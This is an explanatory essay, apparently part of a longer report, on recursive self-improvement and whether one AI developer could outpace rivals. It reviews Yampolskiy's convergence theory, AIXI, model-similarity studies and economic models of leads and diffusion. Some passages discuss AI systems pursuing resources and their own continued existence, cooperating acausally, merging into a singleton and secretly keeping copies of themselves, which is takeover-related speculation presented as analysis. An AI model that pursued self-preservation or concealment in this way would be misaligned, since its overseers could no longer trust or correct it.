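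The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each further unit of progress takes more resources than the last. From their own model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But as with chips, the resources needed to find new ideas have to be compared with the growth in labour that those ideas bring.

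Patel replies to the sceptics that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. In both fields, he argues, persistence and wide reading turn up many ideas that people have missed, and a computer can check the results. The comparison works well for tasks such as making a training program run faster. It is weaker where the only proper test is a large training run, because it can take months of computing to find out that a training method is wrong, far more than it takes to reject a wrong proof.

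Naam and his opponents disagree more about the next few years than about the present. Chan and colleagues also think the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion, although they believe the newest systems are getting close. The gap is a factor of 5 to 10, or between two and three and a half doublings, so it would close in 14 to 20 months if the strength of the loop doubled every six months. It might not close at all if the last tasks proved hard to automate. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how AI companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and the companies publish little of this.

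## Yampolskiy's theory that all self-improving systems reach the same design

One competitor might not need to outrun the others if all of them were heading for the same place. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, proposes an "RSI Convergence Theory", named after the initials of recursive self-improvement. It has five steps:

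1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
2. Self-improving systems that start from different designs all reach that limit in the end, by different routes.
3. Each system then shrinks its own code in order to run faster.
4. The shrinking ends at the smallest program with that level of ability, which is the same program for all of them.
5. The result is a singleton, with one decision-maker in control of everything.

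Yampolskiy heads the passage "theorem" but calls the idea an intuition from a thought experiment, and he offers no proof. He also names three cases in which the systems may not converge:

- Intelligence has no upper limit.
- Several different programs reach the maximum and are equally short.
- The systems are not general, and each suits a different environment.

### AIXI and the shortest program

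Yampolskiy expects the final design to be a practical version of AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string of symbols. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because "print '01' 500,000 times" produces them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the full list.

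AIXI treats the world as the output of an unknown program. It considers every program that fits what it has seen so far, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Suppose it has seen 010101 and earns a point for guessing the next digit correctly. A 10-bit program alternates forever, and a 14-bit program prints the same six digits and then only 1s. If no other program fits, the shorter one gets 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so AIXI guesses 0.

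AIXI's definition takes only a few lines, but no computer can carry it out, because AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish.

### Would all systems reach the same height?

Yampolskiy gives reasons on both sides of step 1. Some problems have a perfect solution. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so no amount of intelligence could improve on the best play. On the other hand, if intelligence is the ability to find patterns, it is always possible to make a harder test by adding another variable to the pattern.

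Physics limits computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³³ times as many as today's AI chips perform. Nobody knows how to build anything close to that. Energy sets a much lower limit for ordinary computers. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can communicate. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, and in that time a two-gigahertz chip runs through 80 million clock cycles.

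These limits depend on how much matter and energy a system has, so a system with ten power stations has a higher ceiling than a system with one. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn facts, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** Our solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
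- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program on the same hardware.
- **Training data.** The data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI might stall its progress before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

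Only the first ceiling is sure to be the same for everyone. Developers who use the same chips and algorithms share the third and fourth until one developer finds something better. The others depend on what each developer owns, its data and its starting point. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion may stop well below the limits of intelligence. If so, different explosions could end at different levels.

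Yampolskiy's own example of convergence is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Some compilers also make the code faster. If such a compiler processes its own code, it might speed itself up by 20 percent the first time and 3 percent the second, and after a few more rounds find nothing to improve. A second compiler with different optimization methods built in would also settle, but at a different point.

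It is also unclear whether a single best design exists. Yampolskiy himself observes that changing a general system usually makes it better in one area and worse in another, and he asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A system that manages factories and a system that breaks codes might each be unbeatable at its own work.

### Would they all find the same program?

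Systems of equal ability can have very different designs. Two programs can both play perfect checkers without sharing a line of code. Yampolskiy therefore needs steps 3 and 4, in which the pressure to save space removes the differences.

However, the shortest program is often not the fastest. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end, but it would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. Real chess programs store huge tables of solved endgames, which make them much longer but much faster. AIXI is the extreme case, with a tiny definition and an infinite running time. Systems optimized for speed would often add code, by an amount that depended on their memory and their tasks.

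Even a system that sought the shortest program could not in general find it. Suppose a million-bit program could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But only a program longer than a billion bits can print that string. This is a contradiction, so the program that calculates complexity cannot exist.

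Self-improving systems could still find shorter and shorter programs, but they would have no general way to determine when they had found the shortest one, and two of them might well stop at different programs. Yampolskiy cites a related result as an obstacle to self-improvement, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary program has a particular behaviour, such as being very intelligent. A time limit on each program would make an exhaustive search possible in principle, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of just 1,000 bits. Yampolskiy also expects harmless errors to build up from one generation to the next, which would leave each system with its own set of errors.

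Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it matters a great deal when identifying the single shortest program. If one candidate is 50 bits shorter than another on one machine, a different machine can easily reverse the order.

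The problem is much worse for AIXI, because no constant limits how much a change of machine can affect its behavior. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI believes that it will probably never get any reward again if it departs from some fixed routine. Unless the routine's own expected reward is close to zero, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never learns that the belief is false. In a test that rewards each correct guess at the next 0 or 1, AIXI can get stuck on a routine that is right a third of the time, while random guessing is right half the time.

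Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule these machines out, although they are deliberately contrived and no engineer would choose one. Extra exploration would free AIXI from a bad starting belief, but it would also make AIXI try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. "An agent similar to AIXI" therefore describes many different agents, some brilliant and some hopeless, rather than a single design that all self-improving systems must reach.

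### Are today's models becoming alike?

Current AI models allow a partial test of this theory, because rival developers train them separately. A model turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar items similar numbers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

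Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could do more tasks were more alike. They then gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and checked whether the same items were nearest neighbours in both kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those in the vision models.

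"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a better argument for convergence than the shrinking of code does. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one, so general models have fewer options. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

The agreement they found was real but partial. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with one vision model and one language model. Among 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, the two models shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. With 15 million pairs, the figure fell to 0.8 percent. Both models might match a car with other cars, but the vision model's closest matches would be cars in the same pose, while the language model's would be cars of the same make. In collections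 this large, two models of the same kind still shared between 35 and 62 percent of their neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that scores on some of the measures rise with a model's size even if there is no real likeness, because larger models have longer lists of numbers and more layers to compare. They shuffled the pairs to see how much agreement arose by chance, and corrected for it. The trend towards the same overall layout then largely disappeared, but better language models still matched vision models more closely on which items were neighbours.

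*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the claim that only neighbourhoods converge, reporting that models agree on a tree of short links connecting all the items. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models merely join an item to its nearest neighbour. They attribute much of the dispute to how strict each test is. Comparing an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 tests the nearest 1 percent, while comparing ten out of 15 million tests the nearest one in 1.5 million. They also question the correction for chance, and say it remains open whether the overall layouts converge.

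Language models are alike partly because developers choose the same basic architecture. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the models' similarity score fell from 0.864 before any training to 0.612 afterwards, on a scale that ends at 1. Gröger and colleagues found that this score, among others, is inflated, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

Language models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions may account for part of this,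 because a tempting wrong answer can mislead every model, and when the answer key is wrong, models that chose the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of real events. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53 percent when it is 0.2.

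All these studies measure how models arrange information and what they get wrong, not what goals they have, and none of the models redesigned itself. People chose the architectures and trained the models on much the same internet text, and some developers train on their rivals' outputs. The similarity is therefore better evidence of diffusion than of Yampolskiy's theory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also remain separate and compete fiercely, even though their models share many errors.

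### Same design, different agents

Even if all self-improving systems arrived at the same program, they could have different goals. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that seeks as little reward as possible. If rewards run from 0 to 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one agent into the other. The two agents have the same design and skill, but each pursues the outcome that the other ranks lowest.

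Two agents with the same goal can still conflict if the goal refers to the agent that holds it. For example, two copies of a trading program, each instructed to maximise the money in its own account, will bid against each other.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a conference version of the theory, Yampolskiy adds that goals will converge as well, because of basic drives such as gathering resources and staying in existence. These drives may well be common, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But they are a reason to expect conflict, because systems that share them could compete for the same resources.

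Sharing a design would not be enough to make these agents a singleton. If one agent defeated the rest, it would be because it was faster or had more resources. Copies could also cooperate, or the agents could agree to merge.

### Copies that predict each other

Yampolskiy speculates that systems with the same design could cooperate without contact, even across cosmic distances, because each could work out what the other would do. Philosophers call this acausal cooperation, since neither system's choice causes the other's.

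In a simple example, two copies of a system must each decide separately whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, cooperating brings 3p points on average, and cheating brings p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating brings more points on average if p is above 5/7, about 71 percent, and p should be well above that for two exact copies in the same situation.

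Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics point out that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so cheating always earns more. A copy that cheats gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Defenders answer that two copies that reason like the critics get only 1 point each, while two that reason like the defenders get 3 each. Nobody knows which view a self-improving AI would take.

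Yampolskiy argues in his own paper that a system can't fully model itself, because doing so would take all of its memory and leave none to record the result. An exact copy is just as large, so neither could predict the other perfectly by simulating it. The copies might instead reason that identical programs facing identical choices will decide alike. But a copy in a leading laboratory and a copy in a trailing one don't face identical choices, since the first may expect to win a fight and the second to lose it.

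The puzzle about causes disappears if the two programs can read each other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. If two owners both submit this program, the programs cooperate, and neither owner can gain by submitting a different one. But each owner has to be sure that the code shown is the code that will run. Even reliable cooperation leaves two parties in place, so it does not amount to a singleton.

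### Merging by agreement

Two AI systems with different goals could create a singleton by building a joint successor and handing everything over to it. They might do so because fighting is wasteful. Suppose they own 100 units of resources between them, a war would destroy 20, and the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of taking what is left. War is worth 48 units on average to the stronger side and 32 to the weaker. Any agreement that gives the stronger side between 48 and 68 units is better for both than war.

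The weaker system would have to insist on a guaranteed share of the successor's resources, because a successor that maximises a weighted sum of the two systems' goals could leave the weaker one with nothing. If the first system's goal has a weight of 0.6 and the second's has 0.4, and a unit of resources advances either goal by the same amount, the successor will spend all 100 of its units on the first goal, where each unit adds more to the sum.

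The two systems could make this bargain without having the same design. A shared design might help, because each side would know how to interpret the other's code, but verifying the other's true goals would still be the main difficulty.

No single line of code in a neural network specifies its goal. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but it doesn't prevent two parties from writing a successor in a form that both can check. They would also have to make sure that neither side had secretly kept a copy of its old system or some of its weapons. Inspection is also risky, because an AI that opens its network to a rival to prove its honesty lets that rival search it for weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did.

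The parties could reduce some of these risks by handing over their resources in stages, so that neither could gain much by cheating at any one stage. A larger obstacle is that the balance of power may be shifting. A leader has good reason to share power with a follower only if it does not expect its lead to grow. If the stronger side's chance of winning a war will rise from 60 to 95 percent within a year, for example, waiting is worth 76 units to it, and the weaker side would have to offer at least that much today.

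## Models of a leader and a follower: when a lead grows and when it closes

A leader that expects its lead to grow has little reason to bargain. Economic models include both the forces that would widen a lead and those that would close it. The most detailed model is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. The title refers to a lead that reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

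### The simplest case

The core of the model is one equation:

d(gap)/dt = φ + λ × gap

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's. At 0 the two are level, at 0.69 the leader's technology is twice as good, and at 4.6 it is a hundred times as good. φ is whatever pushes the leader ahead regardless of the present gap, such as better laboratories. λ is the effect of the gap on its own growth. (λ and β have different meanings here from those in the equation for research.)

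If λ is below zero, a follower that is further behind catches up faster, because it has more to copy. The gap then settles at −φ/λ, where the two forces balance. With φ at 0.1 and λ at −0.2 a year, that gap is 0.5, which means the leader's technology is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. If φ then drops to zero, the gap halves every three and a half years. If λ is above zero, being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, and the gap grows without limit even after φ drops to zero.

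Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a negative λ to study how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. The follower starts six months behind. It does some research of its own and also closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader. Copying accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up instead of six, because it would have less to copy as the gap shrank.

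If the leader advances at a steady speed ν and the follower's own research advances at a slower speed a, the gap in capability settles at (ν − a)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. A faster leader therefore ends up further ahead. But the follower's lag in months is the gap divided by ν, which never settles above 1/δ, or about nine months, however fast the leader advances. Gan chose the numbers to fit judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than taking them from measurements.

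### Adding deployment and hardware

Sytsma adds two more gaps, one in how widely each economy uses AI and one in the hardware available to run it. With x for the technology gap, z for deployment, h for hardware and y for income, the equations (in slightly simplified notation) are:

dx/dt = φ₁ + λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = φ₂ + λ₂z + ρx − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

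dh/dt = φ₃ + λ₃h + μy

Four links join the gaps:

- β is learning by doing. AI systems at work generate data and experience that improve the technology, but only if there is hardware to run them.
- ρ is the effect of quality on use, since businesses adopt better AI more widely.
- τ holds deployment back when it outruns the hardware.
- μ is reinvestment. A richer economy can build more chip factories and data centres.

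If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the sum of the technology gap and the deployment gap. If investment responds slowly, the income gap opens later, but this delay cannot stop a lead that is already self-reinforcing.

A lead can grow in this model even if all three λs are negative. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ is larger than λ₁λ₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04, so setting β and ρ to 0.3 each is enough, because their product is 0.09. The follower copies the leader's technology throughout, but deployment and learning reinforce each other faster than the follower can copy.

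When hardware is scarce, the lead grows if βμ is larger than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If λ₁ is −0.15, λ₃ is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0225, so the lead grows when β is above 0.45. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and earns still more. Neither route requires AI to do any AI research, so an economy could come to dominate without recursive self-improvement.

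### Where the highest value of λ comes from

Sytsma lets λ₁, the λ for technology, range from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The lower end draws on studies of how quickly research loses its value. No historical case could supply the upper end, so Sytsma derives it from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of how much automation could speed up AI software progress. It is the product of four numbers:

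- 1.4 is the recent growth rate of software progress, which has been doubling effective compute about every six months (ln 2 divided by 0.5).
- 3 is the extra speed. If automation makes the leader's progress four times as fast, it gains three times the normal rate on a follower without automation.
- 0.5 is the share of software progress that counts towards technology in general.
- 0.25 is the share of the advantage that survives diffusion.

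The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.525, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. A gap that grows at 0.5 a year doubles in about 1.4 years (ln 2 divided by 0.5). The factors 0.25 and 0.5 are assumptions. Sytsma supports the 0.5 with a study that attributed 40 to 60 percent of AI improvement to better algorithms, but offers no evidence for the 0.25, the share of the advantage that survives diffusion. If that share were only a tenth, the result would be 0.21.

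A more serious problem is the use of 0.5 as λ. The four numbers imply that the leader's technology grows faster than the follower's by a constant 0.5 a year, which is a value for φ in the simple equation. Using it as λ makes the difference in growth rates increase with the gap, and the two soon diverge. The table starts with a leader whose technology is twice as good as the follower's.

| Years | Leader's multiple if φ is 0.5 and λ is zero | Leader's multiple if λ is 0.5 and φ is zero |
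|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 4.2 | 16 | 256 |
| 5.5 | 32 | about 65,000 |

The calculation supports the middle column, while the simulations use the right-hand one. A positive λ may still be realistic, because a leader with better AI researchers could keep increasing its speed advantage, but the estimate of 0.5 doesn't measure that effect.

### What the simulations found

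Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages pushed it ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. These advantages then faded, and the simulation continued to year 20. Investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the rest.

The benchmark for extreme dominance was an income ratio of 100 to 1, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percent a year faster than the follower for twenty years. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

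| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many gaps closed. The third column is less alarming than it looks, because the leaders in those runs were on average only about 30 percent richer than the followers after twenty years.

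In all, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap. Of these, 1,942 included self-improvement, which the model represents as λ₁ above zero. The other 82 reached the gap without it, 80 through reinvestment in hardware and two through deployment and learning alone. Sytsma's blog summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improvement took as little as three years.

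These shares reflect the range chosen for λ₁ and are not probabilities. Any λ₁ above zero makes the gap grow, and five eighths of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 lies above zero, so the choice of range alone made about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs diverge. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter would have diverged. Nobody knows which range is right, so the finding that about half of the runs end in extreme dominance is weak evidence about the real world.

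Comparing the two groups of runs is more useful. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those with a negative λ₁. These figures still depend on the other ranges, but they suggest that most of the danger in this model comes from self-improvement, and that hardware and deployment are much weaker causes by themselves.

Gan's 10.6 percent a month corresponds to a λ of about −1.3 a year, which is below the range Sytsma considers and more than four times its fastest diffusion rate. This is partly because Gan models the leading AI systems, while Sytsma models the technology of whole economies, which presumably spreads more slowly.

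Sytsma also keeps each λ constant as the gap widens. If catching up became easier as a follower fell further behind, some of the gaps that grow without limit would instead level off at a very large size. The model covers only income, leaving out armies, alliances and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader was five times as rich, and let the follower respond. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. The other, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules.

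| Response | Avoided a 100-fold gap, with self-improvement | Avoided a 100-fold gap, without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against a lead built on hardware and deployment but poorly against one built on self-improvement. In the self-improvement cases where strong denial doesn't prevent a 100-fold gap, it delays the gap by little more than a year. This result depends on how Sytsma defines denial. The strong version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a leader's λ₁ of 0.30 would fall to 0.24. Sytsma did not test a response that stopped the leader's automated research altogether.

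Strong denial prevented extreme dominance in about a quarter of the self-improving runs when it began while the gap was still small, twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That fits the self-improving runs, but in the other runs a moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective, and strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

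### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate just by growing, without attacking anyone. It could not if all countries grew exponentially at the same rate, because their relative sizes would never change.

Davidson thinks growth may speed up once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers and use them to produce still more output. (Most economists don't expect a large acceleration, as he acknowledges.) He illustrates this with a curve on which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

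Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace of growth. If k is 0.01, a leader that starts with an output of 2 initially grows at 2 percent a year, and a follower that starts with an output of 1 initially grows at 1 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
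| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

Both countries follow the same curve, with the follower always fifty years behind, but the leader's share of output keeps rising. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so the formula must stop holding before then.

The first objection to this argument is that countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. A country with a quarter of world output, such as the United States, could therefore not outgrow a trading bloc of all the others unless its share rose above half. Davidson considers such a rise possible, because Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which is now 1 to 3, would give the United States about 70 percent of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

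No country makes everything it needs, either. An American economy that stopped trading would have to reinvent the chip-making machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if output doubled at least once a year, the economy would soon recover from even a threefold drop, and that a country able to survive without trade could threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

He finds diffusion, which let China grow so quickly, much harder to answer. Rivals can learn even from an announcement. OpenAI made models like o1 easier for others to reproduce when it published a chart showing that o1 did better with more thinking time.

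AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. American AI might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. Davidson therefore expects the technology to spread widely unless a government makes a large, coordinated effort to stop it, at some cost to its own companies. He thinks the most likely case is that a group of allies extends today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

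If a bloc of 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc, though a shared ideology or a binding commitment could reassure them.

An economic lead might also be temporary, since the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up. But a country could make its lead permanent if, while ahead, it claimed most of the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

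Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but not absurdly so. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots that could build copies of themselves, nine doublings would bring that to $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. It would have to double every month to get there in nine months, before a rival caught up. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, but later added that a burst of software progress beforehand could make faster doubling more plausible.

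### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had withdrawn his 2019 argument about fast progress and fixed lags, returned to part of it in the comments on the essay, arguing that leaks, spying and the study of rivals' products happen at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress a hundred times as fast as normal, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers will still need months to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it will be obsolete. Leaks should also become rarer once AI systems do the secret work.

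Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since a copier starts with more clues. The two then realized they were imagining different followers. Davidson was imagining a Germany that used good AI, bought either from American companies or from Chinese ones slightly behind them. Kokotajlo was imagining a world where only the leader had superhuman AI for several months, and he agreed that diffusion would be almost as fast as progress if everyone had such AI.

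Davidson then conceded that if Germany had only the six-month-old AI, it might well copy too slowly while the leader's software was improving fastest. But once that burst ended, the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. The lead would last only if the leader had by then built more than half of the world's useful factories and machines. Kokotajlo thinks this could happen within months. Davidson doubts it, partly because companies like ASML could refuse to cooperate unless they got a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower instead.

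Kokotajlo's argument is convincing for a leader that can rebuild industry very quickly and keeps its best AI to itself instead of selling it.

### Three loops and who controls them

The number of others a leader would need also depends on how quickly it could turn better AI into factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The software loop is likely to come first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have the data to automate it. The other two loops would then add to it.

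| What drives the explosion | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps speeding up | Who controls it | How concentrated power becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about three months to train a model | about 50% | owners of AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States | potentially very concentrated |
| Software and chip technology | many months to make new chips | about 75% | the same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | more distributed |
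| Software, chip technology and chip production | years to build factories | about 90% | all of these, plus mining, construction and energy, probably including China and the Gulf states | broadly distributed |

The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war. If they are right, the kind of explosion most likely to put one company in charge is also the least certain to happen. Forethought estimates that software could improve about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits, but it also describes a case where progress stalls after a thousandfold gain and everyone has to wait for new chips and factories. A follower that reached the same point during the wait could begin the slower stage almost level with the leader.

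Forethought expects hardware to spread power, whereas Sytsma finds that it can entrench a leader. Their conclusions differ because of who supplies the hardware. Sytsma's model gives each bloc its own stock, which the bloc can enlarge by spending money. In practice, a leader that depends on foreign suppliers has to share its gains with them or spend years replacing them. If the leader is a bloc that includes the suppliers, as the United States and its allies would be, hardware could entrench the bloc while spreading power among its members.

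### When exchange keeps the loop going

In all these models, diffusion helps the follower at the leader's expense. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows it to help both. The model's central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Each small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and to a smaller one if R is below 1. R is closely related to the returns to research effort, which also have a threshold of 1.

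Burtsev then lets gains pass between developers. Suppose an improvement worth 1 at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain the loop alone, because an improvement would shrink to less than 0.03 after ten rounds. If each starts with an improvement worth 1 and they exchange results, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round and about 2.6 after ten. For larger networks, Burtsev puts these numbers in a matrix and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which improvements grow each round once the pattern has settled. If it is above 1, the network sustains itself even if no member could alone.

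Burtsev compares three invented networks:

| | Closed laboratories | Open exchange | Rival blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before a gain feeds back | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Years until someone has human-level AI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Further years to superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The dates mean little because Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. But the open network reaches superintelligence four years before the closed laboratories despite having less research effort and a longer delay, so exchange can matter more than effort or delay.

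This complicates the case for hoarding, because a leader that no longer publishes, hires from rivals or uses their tools may protect its lead but slow its own progress, possibly enough to end its acceleration. A leader whose own R is well above 1 can do this and keep accelerating. Very fast progress could therefore come from a group of developers who stay close together, and would not necessarily mean that one of them is pulling away from the rest.

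### Diffusion in the five models

The models predict different winners largely because their assumptions about diffusion differ. The table also includes work by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the small developer never increased its budget.

| Model | Assumption about diffusion | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | closes the technology gap at 0.30 a year at most; self-improvement outweighs it in most runs | usually grows |
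| Gan | closes the gap at about 1.3 a year, whatever the leader's speed | settles, at a lag of nine months or so at most |
| Davidson | strong, unless a government blocks it | grows only for a country or bloc that has over half of world output and blocks copying |
| Burtsev | passes gains in both directions | can stay small while everyone accelerates |
| Gundlach and colleagues | gives everyone better methods at the same rate | grows at first, then shrinks |

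In all five models, diffusion is a steady flow, but theft would close much of the gap at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a model, and that a thief could keep catching up by theft if it had the skill to run and improve what it stole. In Sytsma's equations, a theft would shrink the technology gap but not the hardware gap, so the lead could start to grow again. If a theft cut the leader's advantage from twofold to 10 percent, and λ were 0.5, the highest value in the simulations, the leader would need about four years to regain its twofold advantage, or less if its extra hardware helped. A follower that could steal a new model every year or two would never fall far behind in technology, though it might still lack the chips to run as many copies.

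## The race between AI developers, 2023 to 2026: is one pulling away?

By late 2026 no AI developer had clearly pulled away. The top American companies' models were within a few months of one another, and the best Chinese and downloadable models were roughly four to nine months behind them. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and at least some of the leading companies have better models that they keep private.

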